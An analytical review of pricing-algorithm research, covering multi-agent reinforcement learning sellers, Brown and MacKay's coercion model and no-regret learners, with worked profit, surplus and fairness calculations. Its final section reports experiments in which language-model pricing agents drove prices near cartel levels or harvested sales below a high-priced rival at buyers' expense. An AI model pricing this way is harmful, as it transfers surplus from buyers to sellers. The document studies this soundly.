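### Where higher profits could come from

Amma sets unit cost at 70% of the selling price. Taken literally, a seller who cuts its price by 10% also cuts its unit cost by 10%, which a real shop could not count on. The seller then always keeps 30% of its revenue, so undercutting is unrealistically attractive. The program may instead have fixed the cost at 70% of the reference price. The table compares the two versions under the softmax rule, again with a reference price of £1 and total demand fixed at 100 units.

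| Prices | Buyers pay | Profit per seller, cost 70% of selling price | Profit per seller, cost fixed at £0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All £0.70 | £70 | £7.00 | £0 |
| All £0.85 | £85 | £8.50 | £5.00 |
| All £1.00 | £100 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| One £0.90, two £1.00 | £94 | £15.60 / £6.40 / £6.40 | £11.50 / £6.40 / £6.40 |
| All £1.30 | £130 | £13.00 | £20.00 |

If cost falls with price, undercutting is profitable down to £0.70, the lowest price the simulator allows. If cost is fixed, the competitive price is £0.85. In both versions, joint profit is highest at £1.30, the highest price allowed, because no buyer leaves the market.

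With total demand fixed, sellers as a group can earn more only by charging more. MAPPO's 47% advantage over IDDPG is well within the range in the table, so higher prices paid by buyers could explain all of it. If total demand in Amma's simulator responds to price, some of the gain could come from selling more or from better timing. Amma doesn't report consumer surplus or a competitive price, which would help separate these explanations.

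Amma reports moderate price volatility and moderate shifts in market share for MADDPG and MAPPO where data were available. Amma interprets these as healthy competition without excessive undercutting, though sellers in a stable cartel would not undercut each other much either.

### Whose profit did the agents maximise?

The study's "global objective" is to maximise the average profit of all three sellers, as a cartel would, but a second formula has each agent maximise its own profit. Amma does not explain how the two objectives are related or which methods, if any, used the average profit in training.

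MADDPG keeps a separate critic for each seller, which suits separate profits. MAPPO's shared critic produces one estimate for the whole market. Amma says it learns to predict "returns" but doesn't say whose. A shared critic can work with separate rewards, so this does not show that the MAPPO sellers had a common aim. But an average-profit target would fit MAPPO most naturally, and MAPPO earned the most. Training MAPPO once on each seller's own profit and once on the average, then comparing the prices, would settle the question.

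### Fairness scores for sellers that lose money

MASAC has a Jain's index of 0.17. With three sellers, the index cannot fall below 0.33 unless at least one of them loses money, so MASAC's value cannot be read as a fairness score. For example, profits of 7, −8 and −9 give an index of 0.17 and a Gini coefficient of −1.07, close to the values reported for MASAC.

The two measures rank MASAC in opposite ways. By Amma's key, a lower Gini coefficient is fairer, so −1.08 would make MASAC the fairest method, while Jain's index puts it last. The Gini coefficient is negative only because total profit was negative, since the gaps in its numerator are never below zero. When total profit is close to zero, the coefficient becomes unstable. Profits of 10, −5 and −4.9 give a coefficient of +100, but if the last seller loses 5.1 instead, it drops to about −101. Jain's index has a different flaw, since it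 gives three sellers that each lose 5 a perfect score of 1.

IDDPG's index of 0.78 may have the same problem. Its profits averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so some runs probably lost money, which may have lowered the index. If so, part of the apparent gain in equality from joint training reflects fewer losses.

It is unclear how any seller could have lost money. If cost is always 70% of the selling price, every sale earns a profit. If it is 70% of the reference price, a seller that charges the lowest allowed price breaks even. Perhaps demand noise pushed sales below zero in some months, or Amma rescaled the profits. The average profit over two years was below 1, which suggests rescaling, since demand noise alone is hundreds of units a month. If Amma subtracted a constant, that would also have distorted Jain's index. For example, profits of 110, 100 and 90 have an index of 0.99,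 but subtracting 95 from each lowers it to 0.27.

MASAC's profits may have been so close to zero, and varied so little, because the sellers ended up at the lowest allowed price, which equaled their fixed cost. Amma suspects "overly aggressive pricing policies", which is consistent with this explanation. If so, buyers paid the lowest prices under MASAC, even though it had the worst scores.

Amma suggests adding twin critics and automatic adjustment of the exploration bonus, but the method as described already includes both. Short training may also explain the result, since the agents made only 400 × 24 = 9,600 pricing decisions. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained two sellers independently with soft actor-critic, a close relative of MASAC, in a simple market. They could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, and in 36% of the cases tested,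 the rival's learned response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. The markets differ too much for 50,000 to serve as a threshold, but Amma's result is poor evidence that this family of methods cannot learn to price profitably.

### Shared information and shared rewards

A railway simulation separates two things that are mixed together in the retail study. *Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Villarrubia-Martin, Rodriguez-Benitez and colleagues, 2025) simulates train operators that compete on some routes and sell connecting journeys together on others. Passengers can decide not to travel. One version has only business travellers, who care little about price, and another adds students, who care a lot. The table shows total profits, averaged over three runs.

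| Method | What operators share in training | Business travellers | Business travellers and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prices | No training | 5,061 | 8,626 |
| IQL-SAC | Nothing | 6,487 | 7,884 |
| MADDPG | Critics' information | 6,433 | 6,517 |
| MAAC | Critics' information | 5,636 | 9,098 |
| VDN-SAC | Reward | 8,127 | 10,268 |
| TD3 | One agent sets all prices | 11,081 | 13,403 |

Letting critics see the whole market brought no reliable gain over independent learning. MAAC did better on average with students, but with a standard deviation of 2,918. With the same underlying learner, sharing the reward raised profits by 25% in one version and 30% in the other. A single agent controlling every service, in effect a monopolist, earned the most. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues note that shared rewards are often impractical because the law limits price coordination.

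The paper describes the methods that earned less than random pricing as struggling. For passengers, low profits could be good news, since rivals that undercut each other can earn less than rivals that price at random. But higher profits are not always bad for passengers in this market, because two operators that each sell one leg of a journey may both charge too much, and a shared goal could make the whole trip cheaper. Profits alone do not show which effect was larger.

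In one test, MAPPO agents with separate rewards mostly did not collude, which suggests that shared information alone does not lead to cartel prices. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game*, let bidders for a public contract choose between a fair price and a collusive one, which paid off only if everybody chose it. Two equally strong MAPPO bidders both chose the fair price 52% of the time and both chose the collusive price 10% of the time. A much simpler independent method, which ignores the state of the market and tries options according to how uncertain their payoff is, reached the collusive outcome 58% of the time.

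Joint training with separate rewards can still lead to high prices. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained four power generators to maximise their own profits, using critics that saw joint market information. They studied three of 18 market settings closely. In two of these, when they forced one generator to bid competitively, its rivals lowered their bids temporarily and then raised them again, as a cartel might do to punish a member. This response vanished when the generators had no memory or put little weight on future profit, but bids did not consistently fall. Limits on the power lines had already given the generators some ability to charge more. The study did not include independent learners for comparison, so it cannot show what joint training added.

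Independent learners can also reach prices well above the competitive level. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, trained two sellers with DDPG, the method behind Amma's independent baseline. When both sellers changed prices at the same moments, the average price ended up 69% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. This fell to 36% when each seller changed its price at random times, and to as little as 28% with a delay in seeing the rival's price. The timing of price changes can therefore greatly affect prices even when sellers share nothing in training.

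### Does the gain in equality recur?

The four-seller giftware study supports Amma's pattern on equality but not on profit. Its jointly trained MADDPG sellers divided revenue more evenly than the independent MADQN sellers, with an index of 0.88 against 0.58, but they earned 91% less. The two methods also choose prices differently, so joint training may not have caused either gap.

An earlier study, Amma (2025), *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing*, also reports both profit and Jain's index, but it has only one retailer. Each of the shop's 60 products has its own agent, and all the agents work towards the shop's total profit. Amma compared ordinary MAPPO with a version that adds graph attention. This network layer lets each agent use information about up to 12 products that customers often buy with its own product, and learns how much weight to give each one.

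The version with graph attention earned more in 10 of 15 training runs. If both versions were equally likely to earn more in any run, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. Prices usually changed less from one decision to the next. Jain's index, which measures how evenly profit is spread across one owner's products, such as mugs and lamps, stayed about the same but tended slightly upwards. The index does not measure fairness between sellers, and a shop has little reason to want every product to earn the same.

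A common reward is acceptable in that setting because a company is allowed to coordinate its own prices. Rivals can come to share an aim outside simulations too, when they buy their pricing software from the same supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites Calder-Wang and Kim, who found that a common pricing algorithm in rental housing takes competitors' profits into account.

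## One fast seller that induces a slower rival to raise its price

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, describe how one seller can bring prices near a cartel's level without sharing a supplier, a reward or any data with its rival. The seller needs software that reacts quickly to the rival's price, and it has to stick to a rule about how to react. The rival has no such software and charges whatever earns it the most at the moment. In the extreme case, the rival charges more than it would as a member of a cartel. Brown and MacKay call this coercion, and buyers can fare slightly worse under it than under a cartel.

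### Speed and commitment

In the model, both sellers set a price at the start of each period without knowing what the other will charge. The slow seller must keep its price until the next period, but the fast seller can see that price and respond.

The speed parameter, α, is the fraction of the period that remains when the fast seller responds. If the slow seller can change its price every hour and the fast one every 15 minutes, the fast seller's response applies for the last 45 minutes, so α is 0.75. The fast seller has no advantage when α is 0 and reacts instantly when α is 1.

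The fast seller follows a rule with two parts, an opening price and a response to each price the rival might charge. The parameter γ is the probability that the rule stays in place for another period. If prices change daily and a rule lasts a month on average, γ is about 0.97. The parameter β is the weight the seller puts on profit one period later. Only the product βγ, which Brown and MacKay call commitment, matters in the model. It is close to 1 when the seller is patient and rarely rewrites its rule.

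Companies that sell pricing software advertise both features. One company that Brown and MacKay cite sells a basic version that updates prices hourly and a premium version that reacts in 90 seconds. Others promise that a seller can "set it and forget it".

The slow seller maximises its profit in the current period. It accounts for how the fast seller will respond within that period, but gives no weight to profit in later periods. Brown and MacKay chose this assumption because it rules out ordinary collusion, in which each member gives up some profit today to keep prices high tomorrow. Any high prices that remain must therefore have another cause.

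### How the threat works

The fast seller chooses a target price for itself and another for its rival. If the rival charges its target, the fast seller keeps its own price. If the rival charges anything else, the fast seller switches to whatever price is then most profitable for itself, which usually means undercutting. The rival will charge its target only if

profit at the target prices ≥ (1 − α) × profit from deviating, before the response + α × profit from deviating, after the response

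for every other price it could choose. This is the rival's incentive constraint. The fast seller looks for the most profitable pair of targets that satisfies it.

The following example is a new calculation that uses simpler demand than Brown and MacKay do. Each seller sells 1 − its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price, and costs are zero. The competitive price is 0.67 and the joint-profit price is 1.

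Suppose the fast seller reacts instantly, charges 0.97 and wants its rival to charge 1.06. At these prices the rival earns 0.446. If the fast seller's price stayed at 0.97, the rival could cut its own to 0.74 and earn 0.55. But the fast seller would immediately drop to 0.69, and the rival would earn slightly less than 0.446. The rival's best price against such a response is 0.71, which also earns it 0.446, so it gains nothing by moving away from 1.06.

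Speed matters because the rival keeps the gains from a price cut until the fast seller responds. If the fast seller responded halfway through the period, the rival would earn about 0.50 on average by cutting its price. The fast seller would then have to choose targets that leave its rival with more profit.

The fast seller also has to be committed to its pricing rule, meaning that it cannot change the rule at will. Otherwise, once the rival charges 1.06, the fast seller could raise its profit from 0.546 to 0.586 by cutting its price to 0.77. A rival that expected this cut would not charge 1.06.

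| Situation | Price, fast / slow | Profit, fast / slow | Consumer surplus | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment (competitive) | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.444 / 0.444 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Instant reaction, no commitment | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.460 / 0.446 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Full commitment, no speed advantage | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.446 / 0.460 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Full commitment, reaction halfway through | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.506 / 0.484 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
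| Full commitment, instant reaction | 0.97 / 1.06 | 0.546 / 0.446 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Cartel (joint-profit) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Speed alone raises prices a little. The slow seller has less reason to cut its price because it knows its rival will respond. The fast seller charges slightly less than the slow one and earns more. Commitment alone also raises prices a little, but it favours the rival. The committed seller opens with a higher price because it knows its rival will partly follow, and the rival then undercuts it. A fast seller that can also commit can keep its own price high and still punish a rival that tries to take advantage of that price.

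Under full coercion, the rival charges more than a cartel would. The fast seller benefits because the rival's higher price sends customers its way. It only has to ensure that the rival earns 0.446, the most the rival could get by deviating.

Buyers lose 0.40 compared with the competitive outcome, but the sellers gain only 0.10 between them. The other 0.30 is lost because some sales no longer take place. Buyers' share of the total gain from trade falls from half to a third.

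The fast seller takes 98% of the extra profit, but Jain's index falls only to 0.99. Each seller would earn most of its profit at competitive prices anyway, so the index barely reflects how unevenly the sellers divide the gain.

### Results from the full model

Brown and MacKay's main example has buyers who react less to price. Each seller sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. Each earns 0.75 at the competitive price of 1.00, and 1.00 at the price of 2.00 that maximizes their joint profit. Speed or commitment alone raises prices to between 1.05 and 1.14. With speed and commitment both at their maximum, the fast seller charges 1.93 and its rival charges 2.15. The fast seller then earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 it would earn as an equal partner in a cartel, and the rival earns 0.76.

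These prices give a consumer surplus of 2.25 under competition, 0.98 under coercion and 1.00 under a cartel. Jain's index is 0.95 under coercion. The difference between coercion and a cartel is small in both examples, so the comparison with competition matters much more to buyers. Brown and MacKay also find that coercion raises prices further above the competitive level when the two products are closer substitutes.

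Less extreme speeds matter more in practice, and they can lead the sellers to split profit evenly. With full commitment, the slow seller earns more than the fast one when α is below about 0.4, and their profits are equal near 0.4. Solving the model at that point gives both sellers a price of about 1.6, which is 60% above the competitive price, and a Jain's index of practically 1. Once α passes roughly 0.5, the fast seller earns more than its share of a cartel's profit. The slow seller's price exceeds the cartel's when α is above about 0.8.

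If the fast seller reacts instantly, it earns more than its share of a cartel's profit even with partial commitment of 0.5. For a very patient seller, this means a rule that lasts only two periods on average. In Brown and MacKay's example, no combination of speed and commitment leaves buyers better off than the competitive price does.

The punishment does not have to be aggressive. If the fast seller promises to match any price its rival charges, and does so instantly, the rival effectively sets the price for both sellers. It therefore chooses 2.00, the price that maximises their joint profit. Each seller earns 1.00 and Jain's index is exactly 1. A fast seller with strong commitment would still rather undercut, because that earns it 1.21. Brown and MacKay also tried a harsher rule, under which the fast seller cuts its price to cost if the rival disobeys, and it led to even higher prices.

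### A rival that learns only from its own profit

So far the slow seller has known the fast seller's pricing rule. Brown and MacKay also simulated a slow seller that doesn't know the rule and may not even know it has a rival. It compares its two most recent prices and profits, then raises its price if the higher one earned more and lowers it if the higher one earned less. Many online shops run similar price experiments. When two sellers both learn this way and set prices simultaneously, they reach the competitive price as long as their adjustments are not too large.

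The fast seller here uses a simpler rule. It starts each period at its target price and then charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price. If it reacts instantly, the best fraction is about 0.92. When the rival raises its price by 1, the rival loses 0.75 units of sales, but the fast seller raises its own price by 0.92, which sends 0.46 units back. The rival's net loss is only 0.29 units, so its customers appear much less sensitive to price than they are.

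Suppose the rival tries 0.80 and then 1.00. Its profit rises from 0.62 to 0.71, a slope of 0.48. With the step size of 0.2 that Brown and MacKay use in one simulation, it next tries 1.10. Its profit keeps rising until its price reaches 1.73, where the rival earns 0.87 and the fast seller 1.07. Given the fast seller's rule, 1.73 is the rival's most profitable price.

In a simulation with α = 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods. For every speed Brown and MacKay tried, some step size brought the average below 10 periods. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed 850,000 periods. Random changes in demand made individual runs noisier, but average prices still reached the same level. If the slow seller changed its price once an hour, the fast seller could coerce it within a day.

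The sellers split profit evenly here too when α is 0.5. Both charge 1.33, a third above the competitive price, and Brown and MacKay's formulas imply that each earns 0.89. Jain's index is 1, but consumer surplus falls from 2.25 to 1.78.

A rival that paid more attention could do worse. Suppose it correctly estimated how its sales depend on both prices, but assumed that its own price had no influence on the fast seller's. Under the rule for an instant reaction, it would keep cutting its price until it reached 0.96. It would then earn only 0.70, and buyers would pay slightly less than the competitive price. (This is a new calculation from the model, not one of the paper's simulations.) Coercion therefore works on a rival that understands the rule and on one that knows nothing about it, but not necessarily on one that understands demand and overlooks the fast seller's reaction.

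Another model suggests that sellers would not keep ignoring their rivals' prices. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), each of two sellers chooses whether to take the other's price into account when it learns, and each is better off doing so, whatever the other chooses. A seller that ignores its rival's price earns less than the competitive profit. If real sellers faced the same incentives, such naive sellers would be rare. But the calculation above shows that taking a rival's price into account may not be an advantage when the rival follows a fast, fixed rule.

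Brown and MacKay calculated the fast seller's rule from the demand for both sellers' products, rather than having the seller learn it in the simulations. A real shop would have to estimate that demand. The results therefore show what a well-informed company could program its software to do, but not whether a pricing agent that starts with no knowledge of the market would discover the same rule.

### High prices without threats

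The fast seller's power comes from its response to the rival's price, but a ban on retaliatory rules would not necessarily bring prices down. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even when the seller that shapes the market never responds to its rival.

Their basic market has two sellers with identical products and no costs. Total demand is fixed at 1, the highest allowed price is also 1, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Competition would push the price almost to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret rule. After T rounds its total profit satisfies

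total profit ≥ profit of the best single price in hindsight − r(T)

where r(T) grows more slowly than T. In the long run, the learner does at least as well on average as if it had known from the start which single price would work best. This is a standard guarantee in machine learning, and it contains no threat. The second seller, the optimiser, chooses its pricing policy knowing that it faces such a learner.

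Even a random policy leads to high prices. Suppose the optimiser picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. A no-regret learner will therefore settle near 0.5 and earn 0.25 on average. The optimiser makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, and the learner takes two thirds of the revenue.

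The optimiser can do better with a different mix of random prices. It can charge the maximum price about 37% of the time and otherwise choose prices between 0.37 and 1, with lower prices more common. It can set this mix so that the learner earns almost the same average profit at any price in that range, but slightly more at higher prices. The learner then settles just below 1 and makes the sale only when the optimiser charges the maximum. The rest of the time, the optimiser makes the sale at a lower price.

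Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimiser's best fixed mix for up to 200 possible prices. Each seller earned about 1/e, or 0.37, so the average price was about 0.74. The mix described above gives the same numbers for a continuous range of prices. The sellers earn equal profits, so Jain's index is 1. If buyers value the product at 1, they keep about 26% of the gain from trade, whereas competition would give them nearly all of it.

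The learner must benefit too. If the optimiser earns c per round on average, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half of those sales, counting ties, for an average profit of at least c²/8. The no-regret guarantee means the learner earns at least this much in the long run. At c = 0.37 the guaranteed profit is only 0.02, so the equal split comes from the numerical results, not the theorem.

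Both sellers have good reason to keep their algorithms if the learner meets a stricter standard called no-swap-regret. Under this standard, the learner could not have gained by systematically replacing any one of its prices with another, such as by charging 0.7 whenever it charged 0.8. The optimiser's best fixed mix is almost as profitable against such a learner as any other algorithm, and the learner has almost nothing to gain by switching. Economists have often held that high prices require either a threat or a seller that fails to maximise its profit, but this outcome involves neither.

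The combination of the sellers' methods affects prices more than either method alone. When both sellers use no-swap-regret rules, prices fall to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices also fall to this level when both sellers use "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose a price that would have done clearly worse on average against the rival's past prices. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) extends the comparison to markets where buyers purchase less at higher prices. In these markets, two ordinary no-regret learners can keep prices high. An ordinary learner and a no-swap-regret learner can also do this for some demand curves, but two no-swap-regret learners never can.

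It is therefore hard to tell whether a pricing algorithm is harmful by examining it on its own. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

The basic market is very stylised. Buyers never leave the market, and each seller sees the probability of each price its rival might set, so the learner can work out what any other price would have earned. The main result also holds when the seller with the higher price keeps some customers, but total demand is fixed in that version too.

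### More sellers, and rivals that can adapt

Both models focus on two sellers, but Brown and MacKay also computed what happens when one fast seller faces several slow ones that all change their prices at the same intervals. The fast seller's power weakens gradually as slow rivals are added. Under full coercion, prices are roughly twice the competitive level with one slow rival and still 18% above it with ten.

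Adding sellers can lower prices much more when one of them uses a no-regret rule. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts from a market of N sellers whose pricing agents have found a stable arrangement, possibly at the highest price. One seller with no more than the median profit then switches to a no-regret rule, which represents a person taking over the pricing. The average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the maximum. This limit is 85% for two sellers, 33% for ten and less than 6% for a hundred.

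The original arrangement was stable, so a seller that switches to a no-regret strategy cannot earn noticeably more than its old profit, which is small when there are many sellers. But a no-regret seller also secures a share of the market's revenue that does not shrink as the number of sellers grows. Total revenue, and therefore the price, must then be low when there are many sellers. But if the remaining agents can adapt their strategies to whoever has switched, prices can stay high with any number of sellers.

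Coercion can still occur in Brown and MacKay's model if the slow seller also cares about future profit. Charging its target price is still an equilibrium strategy, because its price today does not affect which rule it faces tomorrow. But the coercive outcome is no longer the only possible one, since two forward-looking sellers can also collude in the ordinary way. The slow seller's patience therefore makes prices harder to predict but does not make low prices more likely.

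The model takes the difference in speed as given, so the slow seller never buys fast software. It would have a motive to, since it earns little more under coercion than under competition, and Brown and MacKay acknowledge that sellers could enter an arms race over speed. If the slow seller caught up completely, the first seller could no longer punish a price cut within the period, but prices might still stay above the competitive level. Brown and MacKay (2021) found in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that when all sellers use fast algorithms that respond to each other's prices, they can sustain a cartel's price without a cartel's usual strategies.

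Faster learning, unlike a faster reaction, does not always raise a seller's profit. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two sellers choose how quickly their algorithms move from a high price towards a low one. The algorithms always reach the competitive price eventually, so their speed affects only the profits earned before then. If a seller gains more by undercutting a high-priced rival than by matching a low-priced one, each seller wants to learn as fast as possible. In the opposite case, fast learning prompts the rival to cut its price sooner. Both sellers may then choose slow algorithms, and buyers pay high prices for longer. In one numerical example, a seller whose rival learned at a speed of 1 did best at a speed of about 0.91.

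## Language-model sellers against learning algorithms and each other

The pricing agents described so far needed either a calculated rule or long trial and error. A large language model can set prices from a written instruction and a record of past sales, with no training in the market. Bichler and colleagues tested such sellers against standard learning algorithms and against each other. One version took about 71% of the profit against a standard learner, mostly by undercutting it, and buyers kept most of the gains from trade. Another version could see its rival's prices, and when it faced a copy of itself, it charged close to the highest price buyers would accept. Both versions used the same language model, so the difference came from how the researchers set up the agent.

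### From a written instruction to a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) introduced the basic setup in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They placed GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, and told each agent in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Each period, the agent read recent results and the plans and insights it had written earlier, then chose a price. The agents exchanged no messages, but prices soon rose above the competitive level. The experiment lasted 300 periods, far fewer than the Q-learners had needed. Seemingly harmless changes to the instruction's wording affected how far prices rose. The agents' written plans suggested that concern about price wars was one reason for the high prices.

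Bichler and colleagues used this setup in a market with much stronger competition. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 0.10 to supply. Buyers want 1,000 units per period and will pay up to 0.36. They all buy from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sales if they charge the same price. Most agents choose among 21 prices from 0.10 to 0.36, in steps of 0.013.

If both sellers charge 0.139, three steps above cost, each sells 500 units and earns 19.5. A seller that cuts its price by one step sells all 1,000 units and earns 26. When both charge 0.126, undercutting no longer raises profit, because a seller earns 13 either way. The competitive prices are therefore 0.10, 0.113 and 0.126. Buyers purchase the same quantity at every allowed price, so buyers and sellers always divide a surplus of 260 per period. Buyers get all of it at 0.10 and none at 0.36.

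The two main versions of the agent both use Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

- The raw-history agent closely follows the original setup. Every period, it sees both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and it names one price.
- The distribution agent sees a summary of how each of its own recent prices performed, including average sales, average profit and the trend. It does not see its rival's price. It assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and a program draws prices from this distribution for the next 25 or 50 periods before asking the model again.

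Asking the model less often saves money, which matters when a shop sells cheap goods.

### Beating algorithms that are still learning

The distribution agent with 25-period updates faced four standard learners for 2,000 periods, with ten runs against each. Three of them, Exp3, BM-RM and UCB, judge each price by what it earned when they charged it. The fourth, PPO, is the single-agent method that MAPPO builds on. None of them saw the rival's price either. In every matchup, the language-model agent averaged 71–72% of the cumulative profit. During the last 200 periods, it charged less than its rival 57–60% of the time and more 28–38% of the time.

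It won by adapting faster. In this market, any price higher than one that sells nothing would also have sold nothing, and any price lower than one that wins all the buyers would also have won them all. An agent that uses this pattern can learn about many prices by trying one. Exp3, BM-RM and UCB treat the 21 prices as unrelated options, so they have to try each one many times.

Bichler and colleagues found that a short formula could imitate the distribution agent quite well. It favours prices that made money recently and penalises prices above the agent's most-used recent price. With the fitted values, a price one step above the most-used price gets about a seventh of its weight if both earned the same. The formula also keeps a little over half of the agent's recent mix of prices and sometimes selects prices up to four steps higher. When the formula replaced the language model in 70 games,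 its average final price was off by 0.020, a smaller error than with the other decision rules. A seller could perhaps gain much of the same advantage from a few lines of code, without paying for a language model.

The learners' settings probably made them easier to beat. Exp3 chose 30% of its prices at random throughout the contest, and BM-RM chose half at random. A seller can profit from such a rival by charging a moderately low price and waiting for the rival to pick a higher one. Part of the 71% therefore reflects how often the learners priced at random.

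When set to experiment less over time, markets made up only of bandit or reinforcement learners took a median of about 640,000 periods to reach competitive prices. For a shop that changes its price once an hour, that is 73 years, while 2,000 periods is 12 weeks. An advantage that disappears in the long run can therefore still matter a great deal to a real business.

Buyers kept 72–84% of the surplus in the last 200 periods of these contests. They kept 91% in markets of standard learners without UCB, but only after ten million periods. The effect on buyers of replacing one learner with a language model remains unclear, because a fair comparison would need the prices that two standard learners charge each other in their first 2,000 periods.

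### A rival that can evaluate every price

The raw-history agent also did well against slow learners. In one 300-period run against Exp3, it took 63% of the profit. It did much worse against coin betting, a full-information algorithm, which means that it observes the rival's price after each period and calculates what each of the 21 prices would have earned.

Coin betting stayed one or two steps below the language model's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language-model agent stopped pricing high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. This was also a single run, so it shows that a language model can lose badly but not how often.

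A seller's share of profit can also be a poor guide to how well it did. The language-model agent took only 29% of the profit against coin betting but earned about 42 per period. Against another full-information learner, it took 75% but earned only about 31 per period, because prices were low for most of that contest.

Full-information rivals can also benefit buyers. Bichler and colleagues ran the raw-history agent in Calvano and colleagues' market with two slightly different products. When the agent faced a full-information learner, its price ended up, on average over five runs, only 4% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. When it faced a copy of itself, both sellers' prices ended up close to the joint-profit price.

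### What the agent sees affects the price

In the market with identical products, two raw-history agents sold at an average price of 0.322, and buyers kept 15% of the surplus. Two distribution agents cut their prices to about 0.113, and buyers kept 95%. The first result comes from five runs and the second from ten runs each of the 25-period and 50-period versions.

The two types of agent differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the raw-history agent step by step, in the market with slightly different products, to find out which differences mattered. Each of the first six rows below averages five runs, and consumer surplus is for 100 potential buyers.

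| Setup | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-history agent | 1.91 | 33.7 |
| Probabilities instead of one price | 1.94 | 31.8 |
| Rival's price hidden | 1.73 | 49.6 |
| Summary instead of raw history | 1.71 | 50.7 |
| Summary and hidden rival price | 1.61 | 59.2 |
| Summary, hidden rival price, probabilities and 50-period updates | 1.53 | 66.1 |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 71.5 |
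| Joint-profit benchmark | 1.93 | 32.7 |

Asking for probabilities made no useful difference by itself. Changing what the agent saw lowered prices considerably, though the effect of hiding the rival's price varied from run to run. In one run with the rival's price hidden, the sellers still ended about 93% of the way to the price that maximizes joint profit.

The agents' notes changed in the same direction. Agents that saw raw histories and rival prices mentioned rivals' reactions, price wars, undercutting or similar themes in 96–99% of their notes. Agents that saw summaries and no rival prices did so in 3–6%. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may not reveal what determined a price. Still, a plausible explanation is that an agent that sees its rival's prices can anticipate that a price cut will provoke another, while an agent that sees only its own results learns that its product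 has stopped selling at a given price and that a lower price restores sales.

### Anchor and harvest

Competing sellers may set up their agents differently. In one test, a raw-history agent faced a distribution agent that updated every period, and each could see the other's price. After about 45 periods of low and unstable prices, both raised their prices to the top of the range. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. The distribution agent charged the same price in two thirds of those periods. In the rest, it charged 0.347 and won every sale.

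When both agents charge 0.36, each earns 130. When only one charges 0.347, it earns 247 and the other earns nothing. Over the last 100 periods, the distribution agent therefore averaged about 169 and its rival 87, a 66/34 split.

Bichler and colleagues use the term "anchor-and-harvest" for markets in which one agent, the anchor, holds or keeps returning to a high price while another, the harvester, sells just below it. The anchor keeps the general price level high, and the harvester gets most of the sales. The anchor may also briefly drop its price to win back buyers before raising it again. The researchers classify the 66/34 run as "high-price lock-in" because the market price hardly moved, but the distribution agent also gained its lead by selling just below a high-priced rival.

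Other pairings divided the profit even more unequally. When the distribution agent could not see its rival's price, its own price followed the rival's from below, and it took 71% of the profit. A "summary agent", which chooses one price each period from a summarised history, took 86% against a raw-history agent. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with reasoning set to medium, replaced Gemini, the raw-history agent took 96% instead. The shares of 66%, 71%, 86% and 96% each come from the last 100 periods of a single 300-period run, so another run of the same pairing could have a different winner.

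The losing seller still did better than it would have under competition. With 34% of the profit, the anchor earned 87 per period, whereas two distribution agents competing with each other earned about 6.5 each. Even the seller with 4% of the profit earned about 9. The harvester took sales from the anchor, but both sellers' extra profit came from buyers.

### Equal shares, empty-handed buyers

The table shows how profit was divided and what share of the surplus buyers received in the market with identical products. All figures come from the later part of the runs. Jain's index is calculated from the reported profit shares.

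| Sellers | Runs | Largest share of profit | Jain's index | Buyers' share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 distribution agents | 10 per version | – | – | 95% |
| Distribution agent and standard learner | 10 per learner | 72–74% | 0.81–0.84 | 72–84% |
| 2 raw-history agents | 5 | 59% | 0.97 | 15% |
| Raw-history and distribution agents, prices visible | 1 | 66% | 0.91 | 2% |
| Raw-history and distribution agents, raw-history agent's price hidden | 1 | 71% | 0.85 | 39% |
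| Raw-history and summary agents, prices visible | 1 | 86% | 0.66 | 31% |
| Raw-history and summary agents, Terra with reasoning | 1 | 96% | 0.54 | 10% |
| Raw-history and summary agents, Terra without reasoning | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 raw-history agents | 1 | 42% | 0.95 | 38% |
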